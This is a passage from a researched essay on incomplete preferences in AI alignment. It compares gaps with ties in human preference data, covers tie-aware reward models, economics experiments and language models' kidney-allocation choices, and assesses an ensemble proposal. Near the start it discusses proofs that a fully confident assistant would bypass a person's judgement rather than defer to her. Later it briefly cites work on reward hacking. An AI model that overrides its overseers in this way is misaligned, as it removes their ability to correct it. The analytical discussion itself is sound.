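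This restores deference only in a weak form. With one utility, an uncertain assistant always does best by deferring to a rational person, but with two, all that holds is that no other option is better than deferring. If A is in force and the assistant could adopt B, deferring leads to A and acting leads to B, and neither is better. The assistant needs a further rule that stops it from acting when neither option is better, just as an agent with gaps in its preferences needs a further rule that stops it from interfering with its shutdown button. Benavoli and colleagues assume that an undecided assistant takes no action.

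The proofs also assume that the person answers honestly and that asking her does not lower utility. In the version with one utility, an assistant with no uncertainty will not defer, even to a person who never errs, if asking lowers that utility at all. The conclusion that current alignment procedures are "flawed from the start" goes further than the proofs, which show only that a fully confident learner trained on forced choices would have a reason to bypass a person who had done nothing irrational.

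### What datasets do with "can't tell"

In an early and influential experiment, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) let people decline to rank. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* describes how they trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. People could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say they could not compare them. The researchers stored a tie as half a vote for each clip and left pairs that the person could not compare out of the database.

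Contractors were told to use this third answer, "can't tell", if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate, so it was not meant to record gaps in their rankings. For the Atari games, they were told to use it as little as possible. Many such answers were expected in one robot task because the pendulum would be off the side of the screen. Contractors spent three to five seconds on an average comparison, which is hardly enough time to discover that two values are hard to weigh against each other. Most of the discarded answers probably resulted from poor visibility or confusion.

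Even so, we can ask what either treatment would do to a real gap. Suppose the member of the authority is now allowed to decline, and says that she cannot rank A against B or A+ against B. If developers drop both answers, their data contain only her preference for A+ over A. The reward model still gives B a number, based on what it learned from other comparisons, and so still ranks B against A and A+.

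Suppose a person prefers A+ to A but declines to rank B against either. If developers record each refusal as half a vote for each option, the data imply that B equals A, that B equals A+, and that A+ is better than A. No set of rewards can satisfy all three. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley-Terry fit puts B's reward halfway between the other two. It predicts that A+ beats B 68% of the time and that A beats B 32% of the time, although the person declined to rank either pair.

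More recent datasets often leave less room for indecision. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human comparisons, annotators may reject both responses only for egregious faults. If both could be improved but neither contains a critical error, annotators should still choose one. Results from its predecessor, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), gave the designers some reason to require a choice. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so a direct comparison brings out a preference in many apparent ties.

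Other developers remove close pairs after collecting them. Chen and colleagues quote Meta's Llama 3 team, which discarded pairs of similar responses before training with DPO. *RENEW* (2026), a method for learning world models, also excludes ties by default, and counting them as half votes made little consistent difference. But those were exact ties, between predictions with identical errors.

A large share of discarded comparisons is not a sign of many gaps either. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, compared answers to legal questions, discarded the ties and kept 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. The other 2,380 do not reflect human indecision, because a language model labelled each answer and a fixed rule compared the labels. When the documents supplied enough evidence, the rule compared responses on whether they attempted an answer,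 then on faithfulness to the documents, correctness and completeness, in that order, and stopped at the first difference. A tie means that the labels matched on every criterion. The rule cannot produce a gap, because it ranks a more faithful answer above a more complete one however large the loss in completeness.

Ties are also common on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous language models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that 30–40% of the votes in three datasets from the site were draws. Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that the two language models are equally good, and move their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues found that ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by 1–3% in relative terms. Draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest questions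 and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but how close the two models' ratings were barely affected the chance of a draw.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a different pattern in Chatbot Arena data. Among pairs of language models with at least 200 decisive votes, those with closer results had more ties (the correlation between tie rate and winning margin was −0.575). This analysis used each pair's overall results, while Tang and colleagues looked at individual votes, so the two findings may not conflict. Neither supports treating most draws as cases where people could not rank the answers. On an easy factual question, two systems often give the same correct answer, and people who call that a draw have ranked the answers as equal.

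Some annotation schemes offer more than a tie. In a human audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose "Tie" or a separate label for pairs in which both responses were bad or the annotator could not judge reliably. But none of these datasets has a label for two good answers that a person fully understands and still cannot rank.

### Why a tie is not a gap

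Statisticians have long had versions of the Bradley-Terry model that allow ties. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed one in 1967. They reasoned that a judge may be unable to perceive a small difference, so they added a threshold, α:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B) − α))).

The chance of picking B has the same form with A and B exchanged, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If α is ln 3, or about 1.1, two equally good options tie half the time. Roger Davidson's 1970 model gives a similar result by making the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. In both models, a tie is most likely when the rewards are equal and becomes unlikely as the difference between them grows.

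Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, applied the Rao-Kupper model to language model training. They proved that if people have the threshold this model assumes, and break ties at random when forced to choose, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model underestimates differences in reward. With an α of ln 3, the shortfall can reach about 0.51. Their correction makes sense for near-equal answers, such as two almost interchangeable questions about what kind of running programme a user wants.

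In another of their examples, which is less obviously a tie, a user asks about the themes of *Oliver Twist*. One answer lists several scholarly interpretations, and the other explains in simple language how the book deals with poverty. Across ten reward models, the average difference between the answers' scores is zero. Liu and colleagues treat such averages as a sign that people would call the pair a tie, but a person who cared about both scholarship and simple language might find the answers hard to rank and still not think them equally good.

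Chen and colleagues added tie models to DPO and tested them on translation and summarisation. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse, but the versions with tie models avoided most of this damage and kept the language model closer to its original behaviour. For translation, a tied pair was the two different outputs with the closest automatic quality scores. These experiments support using tie models for options of nearly equal quality, which is what their inventors designed them for.

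The effect on a gap would be different. Training on a tie pushes the two rewards together. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which uses a tie model to train video generators, describes this as an advantage, since the reward differences of tied pairs cluster near zero. *SoliReward* (2025) goes further and pairs good videos with each other as ties, to keep a reward model from giving a few of them extreme scores. Applying the same training to the organ rules would pull the rewards of both A and A+ towards that of B, and so towards each other, although A+ is clearly better than A.

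If the judge only notices differences larger than a threshold α, a small improvement to A can still leave it unranked against B. Suppose A+ is 0.6α above B, and A is 0.6α below it. Both are too close to B for her to notice a difference, but A+ is 1.2α above A, which she does notice. This is also how a person can fail to distinguish neighbouring cups in a series of coffees with slightly increasing amounts of sugar and still tell the first from the last.

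The model fails when we add a second improvement, A++, which scores 11 on lives and 4 on fairness. The member of the authority clearly prefers A++ to A+ and A+ to A, so each step must be larger than α, and A++ must be more than 2α above A. But she cannot rank either A++ or A against B, so both must lie within α of B, and therefore at most 2α apart. She cannot rank B against any rule that scores between about 8.15 and 13.5 on lives, yet she ranks all of those rules against one another without hesitation, so poor perception of small differences does not explain her difficulty with B.

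Benavoli and colleagues draw the same distinction. They allow for people who call two options incomparable because the options are too close to tell apart, but they count a pair as truly incomparable only when several utilities conflict.

Treating a gap as a tie also leaves earlier training to determine which option the system favours, even though the person declined to rank them. When people's picks are split evenly, the formula that Chen and colleagues use leaves the original ratio of probabilities unchanged, so a language model that was five times as likely to recommend A as B stays that way.

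### Weighted sums and Pareto fronts

Perhaps developers should measure lives and fairness separately instead of asking which rule is better overall, though they would still have to combine the measurements. Wang says the planning software in a self-driving car typically adds up weighted penalties for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, and picks the path with the lowest total. Engineers choose the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims the result is a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk.

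A weighted sum shows which values go into it, unlike a reward learned from overall comparisons. But once the engineers fix the weights, every pair of paths has a ranking, and the system has no record of whether another reasonable set of weights would have reversed it.

Developers can avoid choosing weights by computing a Pareto front, like the frontier of liver policies. But as we saw, one option on a frontier can still be better overall than another. Wang adds that a front does not distinguish gaps from ties. A and B are both on the front whether the authority cannot rank them or is sure that the weight on lives is exactly 5/9, which would make them equally good.

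Another common alternative is a hard constraint. The authority could require an average fairness score of at least 5 and then maximise lives. This ranks every pair, but Bowling and colleagues show that such constraints can violate independence. The compromise rule E, which scores 7.5 and 6.5, satisfies the constraint and A does not, so the authority prefers E. But suppose a fair coin toss decides whether each option is replaced by B. Both lotteries then average more than 5 on fairness, and the one that includes A saves more lives on average, so the authority prefers that one.

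In the set-of-weights model, a weighted sum admits one weight, a Pareto front admits every weight from 0 to 1, and the authority admits those from 0.4 to 0.7. The two extreme weights are enough to reproduce the authority's ranking, so a system could represent it exactly by giving each rule two scores, its total at a weight of 0.4 and its total at 0.7. A Pareto front computed from these totals would exclude the earlier rule that scores 11 on lives and 1 on fairness, because A beats it at every admissible weight. A front computed from the lives and fairness scores would include it.

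To learn such scores, a system needs answers that a forced choice does not allow. In a small simulation, Benavoli and colleagues let a person with two utilities keep both options whenever each was better on one utility. From 100 of her choices, the learner recovered both utilities, up to changes of scale that preserve each ordering. The simulated person declined to choose only when her utilities conflicted, but a human annotator may also decline because they are tired, confused or reluctant, or think the two answers are equally good.

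## How often do people and language models decline to rank options?

People can decline to rank two options for reasons other than a gap in their ranking, so economists have designed experiments, mostly using small sums of money, to distinguish gaps from ties.

### Urns and gambles

A person who thinks two options are equally good has no reason to give up money for more time to decide. Danan and Ziegelmeyer based an experiment on this idea in *Are preferences complete?* (2006). People chose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely prizes, and could postpone the choice until a second session. Those who decided at once received a small extra gain, which an indifferent person would take (Danan, *Dissertation Abstract*, 2005). People still postponed often enough for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to call their preferences "significantly incomplete". However, someone with a complete ranking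 today might also pay to wait if she thinks her tastes could change.

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) avoided this problem by using a series of choices. Each person picked a winning colour, red or black, and then made 21 choices between two urns of 100 balls. Urn A held 100 red balls in the first choice, 95 red and 5 black in the second, and so on down to 100 black. Urn B held the same unknown mixture throughout. Drawing a ball of the winning colour paid €15. Instead of picking an urn, people could say they were indifferent and let a fair chance device decide.

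Someone who has settled on a single value for urn B can be indifferent at most once. If she bets on red and thinks urn B has 50 red balls, she is indifferent only when urn A also has 50. But if she can say only that urn B has between 40 and 60 red balls, she can't rank it against an urn A with 45, 50 or 55. About half of the subjects chose the chance device more than once.

This works as a small-improvement test because five more winning balls clearly make urn A better, yet many people's answers stayed the same. But the gap in their rankings comes from not knowing what urn B contains, so they could rank the urns if they looked inside it. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment, hardly anyone chose the chance device more than once.

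The journal version, Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), more cautiously reports that about half of the participants' choices conflict with models that assume both complete preferences and certainty independence. Certainty independence roughly means that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome doesn't change their order. Someone who violates only certainty independence might rank every option and still choose the chance device because she prefers the mixture to either urn.

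### "I don't know how I rank" them

A more direct method is to ask people whether they can rank the options. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, had 639 people compare pairs of gambles that paid out depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. People could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know. An algorithm then used their answers to predict which of two other gambles they would prefer, and some people received a bonus based on the prediction. The algorithm ignored every "I don't know", so people had a reason to give that answer when they were unsure.

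In this experiment, 39% of people said "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. The most undecided person did so in 17 of 50 comparisons. People seemed to distinguish this answer from a tie. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and less than 1% said they didn't know. The gambles that people couldn't rank also differed more in their payments, on average, than those they ranked the same.

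Uncertainty about the word of the day explains little of this, since 37% of people still said "I don't know" at least once in a version with known probabilities. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the main source is people's unsettled attitudes to risk. These results don't necessarily conflict with Cettolin and Riedl's, because a person could occasionally say "I don't know" in 50 comparisons and still hardly ever choose the chance device twice against a sure payment.

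Nielsen and Rigotti also found that 76% of a new group said "I don't know" at least once when the gambles were more complex and ambiguous. In one comparison, each gamble included a different hidden payment, and 36% of people said they didn't know. In two others, the payments were long formulas with hidden amounts, and about half said the same. These people lacked information or found the algebra difficult, so we can't learn much about their values from their answers or conclude that complexity doubles the number of people with gaps in their rankings.

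The 3% rate could also be an underestimate. When people made the same comparisons without the option to say "I don't know", they went against 14% of the clear preferences they had stated. These reversals were most common on questions where other people tended to say "I don't know", which suggests that some reflect gaps in preferences that people hadn't noticed. Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that 95% of people reversed at least one clear preference adds little evidence of such gaps, because if everyone made random mistakes 14% of the time, over 99% would reverse at least once in 45 comparisons.

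Letting people decline to choose may also make their remaining choices more consistent. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) found that most people who sometimes put off a choice departed from utility maximisation mainly by hesitating, not by contradicting themselves. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences fitted most of them better than one with complete preferences.

### Money against fairness

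Gambles for money all pay out in the same currency, so we might expect few gaps in how people rank them. Qiu and Ong (2017), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, studied a choice in which two values conflict. One person proposes how to divide €20, and another accepts or rejects the division. If she rejects it, both get nothing. A receiver offered €3 has to weigh the money against being treated unfairly. She knows the consequences of each answer, so any indecision doesn't come from ignorance of them.

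Qiu and Ong also let people set a probability of accepting. Over 90% chose a probability other than 0% or 100% at least once, and those people randomised for 53% of the possible divisions on average. They took longer over these decisions and were willing to pay to have the random choice carried out, which an indifferent person would have no reason to do.

However, someone can want a random choice even if her ranking is complete. In the organ case, suppose she judges each option by its lowest total across the admissible weights. Rule A gets 6.4, rule B gets 6.9, and a fair coin toss between them gets 7.1. She would pay a little for the toss, even though her ranking is complete because her method gives every option a single number. Qiu and Ong would describe her as using a cautious rule to complete an incomplete ranking. She may have reached her ranking that way, but her choices would be the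 same if she hadn't.

In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) distinguish three reasons people deliberately randomise their choices: indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. They worked out which choices broad classes of complete preferences would allow, and found that many of the choices that conflict with standard expected utility theory are not among them. So hedging doesn't explain all the hesitation economists have measured.

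### Choosing who gets a kidney

In 2021, McElfresh and colleagues published a series of hypothetical choices about which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients are described by their age, drinking habits and number of dependents. In one version, people could also choose to flip a coin. According to Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, participants often chose this option.

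Flanigan and Si also examined 20 interviews from another study, in which each participant talked through three choices about who should get a kidney. One choice was between a patient who would live ten more years and had a dependent, and a patient who would live twenty more years and had none. A participant who considered what ten years would mean for a child said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision in the transcripts, such as going back and forth, hedging, self-correction or discomfort with choosing. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews, and signs in two or more choices in 8 interviews.

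These figures show that difficulty is common, but they don't measure how many people faced a gap. Someone may correct herself on the way to a firm answer, or be sure that a decision is right even though she would lose sleep over it. The interviews do show that people can describe their conflicting considerations, which a button for flipping a coin cannot record. Flanigan and Si's model of choice, which they also use to simulate learning from such reports, distinguishes conflict between strong priorities from indifference.

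Choosing to toss a coin is also ambiguous when two patients need the same kidney. Someone might choose it because she thinks both have an equal claim and that giving them equal chances is the fairest way to respect it. She ranks the coin toss above either choice, so her answer doesn't express indecision. The transplant authority's patients might likewise regard a lottery as fair, even if the authority could say which of them would benefit more.

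### Models that rarely flip the coin

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave 14 of these kidney choices to nine language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro. The models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not hold for those of late 2026.

The models almost never flipped the coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, but much less than people. Dickerson and colleagues then replaced the coin with other ways to avoid choosing, such as saying that both patients deserved the kidney, they were too similar, or the model needed more information. The models rarely used these either.

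One explanation is that the models' choices follow a rigid ranking of considerations. In a separate set of comparisons, both DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, whatever the patients' health and drinking habits. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always favoured the patient who drank less. If one consideration always overrides the others, any two patients who differ on it can be ranked. The 289 people who made the same comparisons generally put age before drinking, but might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a serious illness.

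Alternatively, a model may have no settled ranking but still name a patient because it learned in training to give definite answers. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that models give definite answers even when a ranking plainly has a gap. It gives models a list of preferences that doesn't determine which of two bundles is better. For example, if we know only that someone prefers tea to coffee and cake to biscuits, we can't tell whether she would prefer tea with biscuits to coffee with cake.

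When the list doesn't settle a comparison, the correct answer is "can't decide", but two models almost never gave it, even when the list was in ordinary language. Instead, they tended to supply a lexicographic rule, on which the most important item decides. They correctly answered every matched comparison that had a definite answer, so they understood the task. The test used preferences given to the models, so it doesn't show whether their own choices have gaps. But it does show that a model's definite answer is weak evidence of an underlying ranking.

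### Teaching a model to hesitate

Dickerson and colleagues also trained four smaller open models on human decisions from the kidney study, in which 132 people had each judged 40 cases. They used each person's first 30 decisions, 3,960 in total, for training and the last ten for testing. None of the models had flipped the coin before training, but afterwards they did so in a substantial share of cases. Their accuracy in predicting people's answers, including coin flips, rose from 41–46% to 56–66%.

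Even after training, more than 60% of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models didn't flip the coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the training didn't teach the models when indecision is appropriate.

That may be true, but these percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how much people differ. Suppose that in each case, a quarter of people would flip the coin, and that a model flips it at random a quarter of the time. Then 75% of the model's coin flips would be in cases where the person made a choice, and the model would miss 75% of the person's coin flips. The training prompts described the patients but not the person judging them, so even a model that had learned exactly how often people flip the coin for each pair would make many such errors. In a separate test, Dickerson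 and colleagues showed models examples of an individual's choices, but the models still didn't recover that individual's preferences.

### Large majorities from narrow ones

*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models chose between safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity in ten scenarios. Neither people nor models could decline to choose. In one scenario, a user who has had a bad day at work and has little in savings asks an AI system for help with a resignation letter. The system can either take the user through the financial consequences first or simply write the letter.

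The study included 1,649 people in the United States and 23 language models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It presented each scenario twice, with the order of the options reversed, and counted a choice only if it was the same both times. The models also answered 21 wordings of each scenario. In five scenarios, most of the models' choices agreed with the majority of people.

| Values in conflict | Majority choice | Share of people | Share of model answers |
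|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and autonomy | Honesty | 62% | 99% |
| Helpfulness and autonomy | Helpfulness | 64% | 98% |
| Safety and helpfulness | Safety | 57% | 92% |
| Helpfulness and honesty | Honesty | 72% | 87% |
| Helpfulness and equity | Helpfulness | 52% | 65% |

Mitic and colleagues summarise their results as showing that answers chosen by 52–74% of people made up 87–99% of the models' answers. Their figures for individual scenarios are a little less uniform. The models reach only 65% in the last row, and the 74% comes from a scenario about satire in which most of the models' answers disagreed with the human majority.

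The models agree with each other more than people do, but this isn't evidence that people have more gaps in their values. A split of 62% to 38% could come from people who each have a complete ranking and simply disagree. Dickerson and colleagues' forced choices have the same limitation. In their data, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of answers from each model they list. The 17% reflects differences between people, whereas a model's percentage shows how much its own answers vary when researchers repeat the question.

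Answers that changed with the order of the options are more relevant to gaps, but Mitic and colleagues left them out of the shares in the table. Depending on the scenario, between 12% and 27% of people switched when the order changed. They took an average of nine seconds longer on the pairs where they switched, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Mitic and colleagues interpret the switches as near-indifference. But a person who faced a gap might switch for the same reason as someone who faced a tie, because her values don't settle the choice and the order can tip it.

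### Do language models have complete preferences?

Some researchers draw stronger conclusions from models' choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) computes utilities from preferences elicited from language models and reports "coherent, emergent value systems". *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that completeness is "near-perfect for most models" in choices between investment portfolios.

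These utilities, like a reward model's scores, rank every pair, including any that the model's choices leave unsettled. If they predict the model's choices well, that is evidence that the choices are consistent with one another, but it doesn't show that the model would rank every pair if it could decline. Benavoli and colleagues' objection to forced choices in alignment data also applies to any test in which a model has to name one of two options.

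In the portfolio study, models answered with a single token (a word or part of a word), so they had little room to express indecision. Models with high completeness didn't always treat two identical portfolios alike. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B, which strongly favored one position or label, scored practically zero on the test of whether they did. A model that always picks the first option answers every pair, but its answers don't rank the portfolios.

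Consistent choices may also depend on features that have nothing to do with value. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, studied questions with several good answers, such as what to name a child. They found that models have strong and reproducible preferences for or against some of the 29 answer features they examined, which included length, alphabetical order and the mix of vowels. A model might therefore pick one of two unranked options every time because of the vowels in it. Someone who looked only at how often the model chose that option could conclude that it was much better by the model's standards.

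The evidence that models' choices are consistent is also mixed. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* asked seven open-weight models to compare city populations, the half-lives of atoms, jokes, and groups of people whom a runaway car might hit. No single utility function could explain the cycles in their choices, even allowing for random noise and the effects of wording and order. We would expect such cycles from a system that weighs the same values differently on different occasions. But populations and half-lives have a correct order, so when a model's answers about them shift between rankings, the cause must be ignorance rather than a gap in the true ranking.

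### What a small improvement would add

A coin flip or refusal isn't enough to show that a ranking has a gap, and a definite answer doesn't rule one out. The small-improvement test can help because slightly improving one option breaks a tie but may leave a gap. The test also works with forced choices if we can repeat them, as we can with a language model by starting a new conversation each time.

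Suppose we ask a chooser many times about the organ rules A and B and the slightly improved rule A+. The table shows how often we would expect each choice. The third row assumes that random mistakes lead the chooser to pick A+ over an equally good rule 60% of the time.

| How the chooser decides | A over B | A+ over B | A+ over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed weight, A and B tie | 50% | 100% | 100% |
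| One fixed weight, B slightly ahead of A | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| A and B tie, with random mistakes | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Weights vary from 0.4 to 0.7 | 48% | 58% | 100% |

The last row is the only one in which the chooser always recognises A+ as an improvement on A without letting that improvement settle the choice against B. Without the comparison between A+ and A, we couldn't tell varying weights from random mistakes. We still couldn't tell from the pattern why the weights vary. A model might, for example, be reproducing disagreements among the people who wrote its training data, or be uncertain about what its instructions require.

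Cettolin and Riedl have in effect run this test on people, though with an urn whose contents nobody knew. Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles would allow another version, because some of them pay more than others whatever the word of the day is. If someone can't rank either of two such gambles against a third, the improvement wasn't enough to let them choose. Nielsen and Rigotti instead took each gamble that a person couldn't rank against the reference gamble, and looked at the gambles that paid at least as much as it in both cases. When people did rank one of these against the reference, they preferred it 87% of the time, as they should if their preferences are incomplete but consistent. This doesn't show how often an improvement left them undecided.

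If the choice is about which patient gets a kidney, a person who still flips the coin after one patient's expected survival rises by a month doesn't regard the two choices as equally good. But she may be able to rank them and still think a lottery is fairest. It would be better to ask about two treatments for the same patient and to let the respondent answer "I cannot rank them" without also choosing a lottery. As with the allocation policies, the respondent would need to know exactly what each treatment would do.

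Neither Dickerson and colleagues nor Mitic and colleagues improved one option in small steps to see when a model's choice changed. Mitic and colleagues' method would make this fairly easy. In the scenario that set helpfulness against equity, the models switched about 30% of the time when the options changed places. Researchers could make one option slightly better and ask again in both orders. If the options were tied, any improvement the model can detect should end the switching. If there is a gap in the ranking, the switching should continue until the improvement is large. If the model also switches between the original option and its improved version, the order is affecting its answers even when one option is clearly better, so the switching is not evidence for or against a gap.

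## Can a system tell an unrankable pair from a close call?

Researchers can test from the outside whether a chooser's ranking has gaps. A system that makes choices for people would have to identify gaps itself, and tell them apart from ties and from pairs it has too little information about. Wang argues that current AI agents cannot do this, and calls this the Identification Problem.

The argument applies to agents designed as optimisers. If an agent maximises one objective function, it either ranks any two options or treats them as tied. A Pareto front doesn't show which pairs on it are unrankable, and no later step can recover that information.

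Another suggestion is to use entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its probability over the options. A 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 10/90 split has about 0.47 bits. Wang objects that high entropy may come from a gap, a tie or ignorance. A gap can also produce low entropy. A person who answers with whichever admissible weight comes to mind would pick a rule that scores 13 on lives and 4 on fairness over B about 94% of the time. The entropy is only 0.33 bits, yet the two rules still form a gap.

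Ordinary software has always had the same limitation, and Wang admits that people have used it without complaint. He thinks the problem matters more for AI agents because they are more general and people supervise them less directly. He imagines ethics experts who agree completely about the values at stake and are certain that no exact weighting of those values is correct. An agent that ranks every pair would misrepresent these experts' views, even though the experts are neither uncertain nor divided.

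### Can language models label hard choices?

Wang doesn't think language models solve the problem. He accepts that a model told about Sartre's student can say that the choice is hard and give the reasons for each option, and he criticises Chang and Goodman for not discussing this. But in his view, a model asked to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona is predicting what someone making that choice would write, not weighing money against architecture.

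That may be true, but the model's label could still be correct, which is mainly what the traveller needs. A doctor can recognise that a patient is in pain without feeling it, and a model might detect that a traveller's values don't settle a choice between holidays without wanting a holiday itself.

Wang's more practical objection is about the training data. He grants that a model could in theory learn to predict which choices people find hard in this sense. But you can rarely tell from people's choices whether they faced a gap, faced a tie or didn't know which option was better. He also doubts that ordinary annotators could reliably use a label such as "incommensurable", because drawing the distinction takes careful thought about the concepts. Experts could use it, but a small group of them wouldn't represent everyone else.

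Annotators may not need to know the concept, however. They could take the small-improvement test, with "I can't decide" allowed as an answer, and researchers could infer the label from the pattern of answers. The people in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment could usually tell indecision from a tie when they compared a gamble with itself. But that was the easiest possible tie, so we can't assume people would do as well with two different options.

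It is less clear how well language models apply such labels today. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* notes that models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases, and may say they are picking at random. But a model may refuse only because the subject is sensitive. Sartre's student is also a famous example of a hard choice, so a model could call it hard from memory.

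*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* avoids both difficulties by giving models lists of preferences from which the correct answer follows by logic. The tests covered four models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and ranged from 10 items to 100 or more. Two models almost never answered "can't decide" when the list left a comparison open. Newer models may do better. However, a fluent discussion of a famous dilemma is not good evidence that a model can recognise a gap in a ranking.

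### An ensemble that has to be unanimous

Wang's proposed remedy builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz's comparison of permissible rankings to the members of a jury. Wang suggests using an ensemble, or group, of reward models that each weigh the objectives slightly differently. The agent prefers one option only if every model scores it higher, and treats two options as equal only if every model scores them equally. Otherwise, it flags the choice as hard.

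We can try this on the organ rules, with three reward models that put weights of 0.4, 0.55 and 0.7 on lives.

| Weight on lives | A | A+ | B | A or B? | A+ or B? | A+ or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.40 | 6.60 | 7.80 | B | B | A+ |
| 0.55 | 7.30 | 7.58 | 7.35 | B | A+ | A+ |
| 0.7 | 8.20 | 8.55 | 6.90 | A | A+ | A+ |
| Unanimous? | | | | No | No | Yes |

The ensemble passes the small-improvement test because it prefers A+ to A but can't rank either of them against B. This result depends on requiring unanimity. With a majority vote, B would beat A and A+ would beat B, each by two to one, so the small improvement would settle the choice, as it would if the three totals were averaged.

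As we saw, using only the weights 0.4 and 0.7 gives the same ranking of the organ rules as using the whole range between them, so including the model at 0.55 doesn't change the ranking.

This makes it harder to distinguish the ensemble from robust optimisation, a standard technique for choosing well when the correct weights are uncertain. Wang says that robust optimisation uses a continuous range of weights and assumes that one of them is correct, whereas his ensemble uses several precise weightings and assumes that none is uniquely correct. But both approaches rank the organ rules in the same way. They differ only in what their designers believe about the weights, and the ensemble's output does not show whether those beliefs are right. The ensemble will flag A and B even if there is a true weight on lives, such as 0.6.

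Someone also has to decide which weights are permissible. Wang presents the ensemble as a conceptual proposal and doesn't claim to have shown that it is feasible. The proposal shows that a system can represent gaps, which a single reward model can't, once its designers have specified the range of weights. It leaves open how a system could discover that range.

### Disagreement that more data would remove

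If the range emerged from training instead, a rule of unanimity would flag many pairs as unrankable only because the training data didn't settle them. Developers already train ensembles of reward models, and these often disagree. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), researchers trained several reward models in the same way on the same human comparisons, all on top of one small language model. The models still disagreed about the same pairs of answers in tests of chat, safety and reasoning, though nobody had given them different values.

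Most research treats such disagreement as ignorance about a true reward. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for measuring uncertainty in reward models, has a model predict upper and lower bounds on each answer's reward, to reflect what it could not learn from limited data. Two answers with overlapping ranges are not necessarily unrankable, just as Gert's ranges overlap for A and A+ even though A+ is better at every weight.

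Developers also tend to reduce the disagreement to a single number. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), a natural precaution is to lower an answer's reward when that reward is uncertain. An extreme version would use the lowest score each answer gets from any model, which ranks B first, then A+, then A. This may stop a system from exploiting errors in its reward models, but it hides the gap.

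There is a standard way to separate ignorance from other uncertainty. *AERO* (2026), a method for deciding which comparisons to ask people about, calculates

uncertainty between models = entropy of their average prediction − average entropy of their separate predictions.

The last term is the uncertainty within each model, which remains even if we know which model is right. The usual assumption is that more data would remove the uncertainty between models but not within them. The table applies the formula to predicting whether a person will pick A over B.

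| Situation | Predictions | Total | Within models | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Half are sure of A, half of B | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| A tie, with plenty of data | All say 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| A gap, with plenty of forced choices | All say 48% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Wang's ensemble | One is sure of A, two of B | 0.92 bits | 0 | 0.92 bits |

The formula separates the first situation from the next two, but it cannot distinguish a gap from a tie. It also groups Wang's ensemble with ignorance, although no amount of data would change weights that the designers have fixed. We can't find gaps by training an ordinary ensemble on more forced choices and looking for the disagreement that remains, because the models' predictions converge on A against B being a close call. *AERO* uses the uncertainty within models to filter out ambiguous pairs, which would probably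 include real gaps.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures human uncertainty by collecting several ratings of each action and calculating how much they vary. It treats a wide spread as disagreement among annotators, which isn't evidence that any of them faced an unrankable pair.

Another approach is to recover several rankings from one chooser's repeated answers, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* does for language models. But ignorance can also produce several rankings. The choices of one small model, OLMo 3 7B, were spread over the equivalent of about 2.4 rankings on moral dilemmas and 4.9 on the populations of American cities, so more rankings aren't a sign of more gaps.

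### Conflict and indifference

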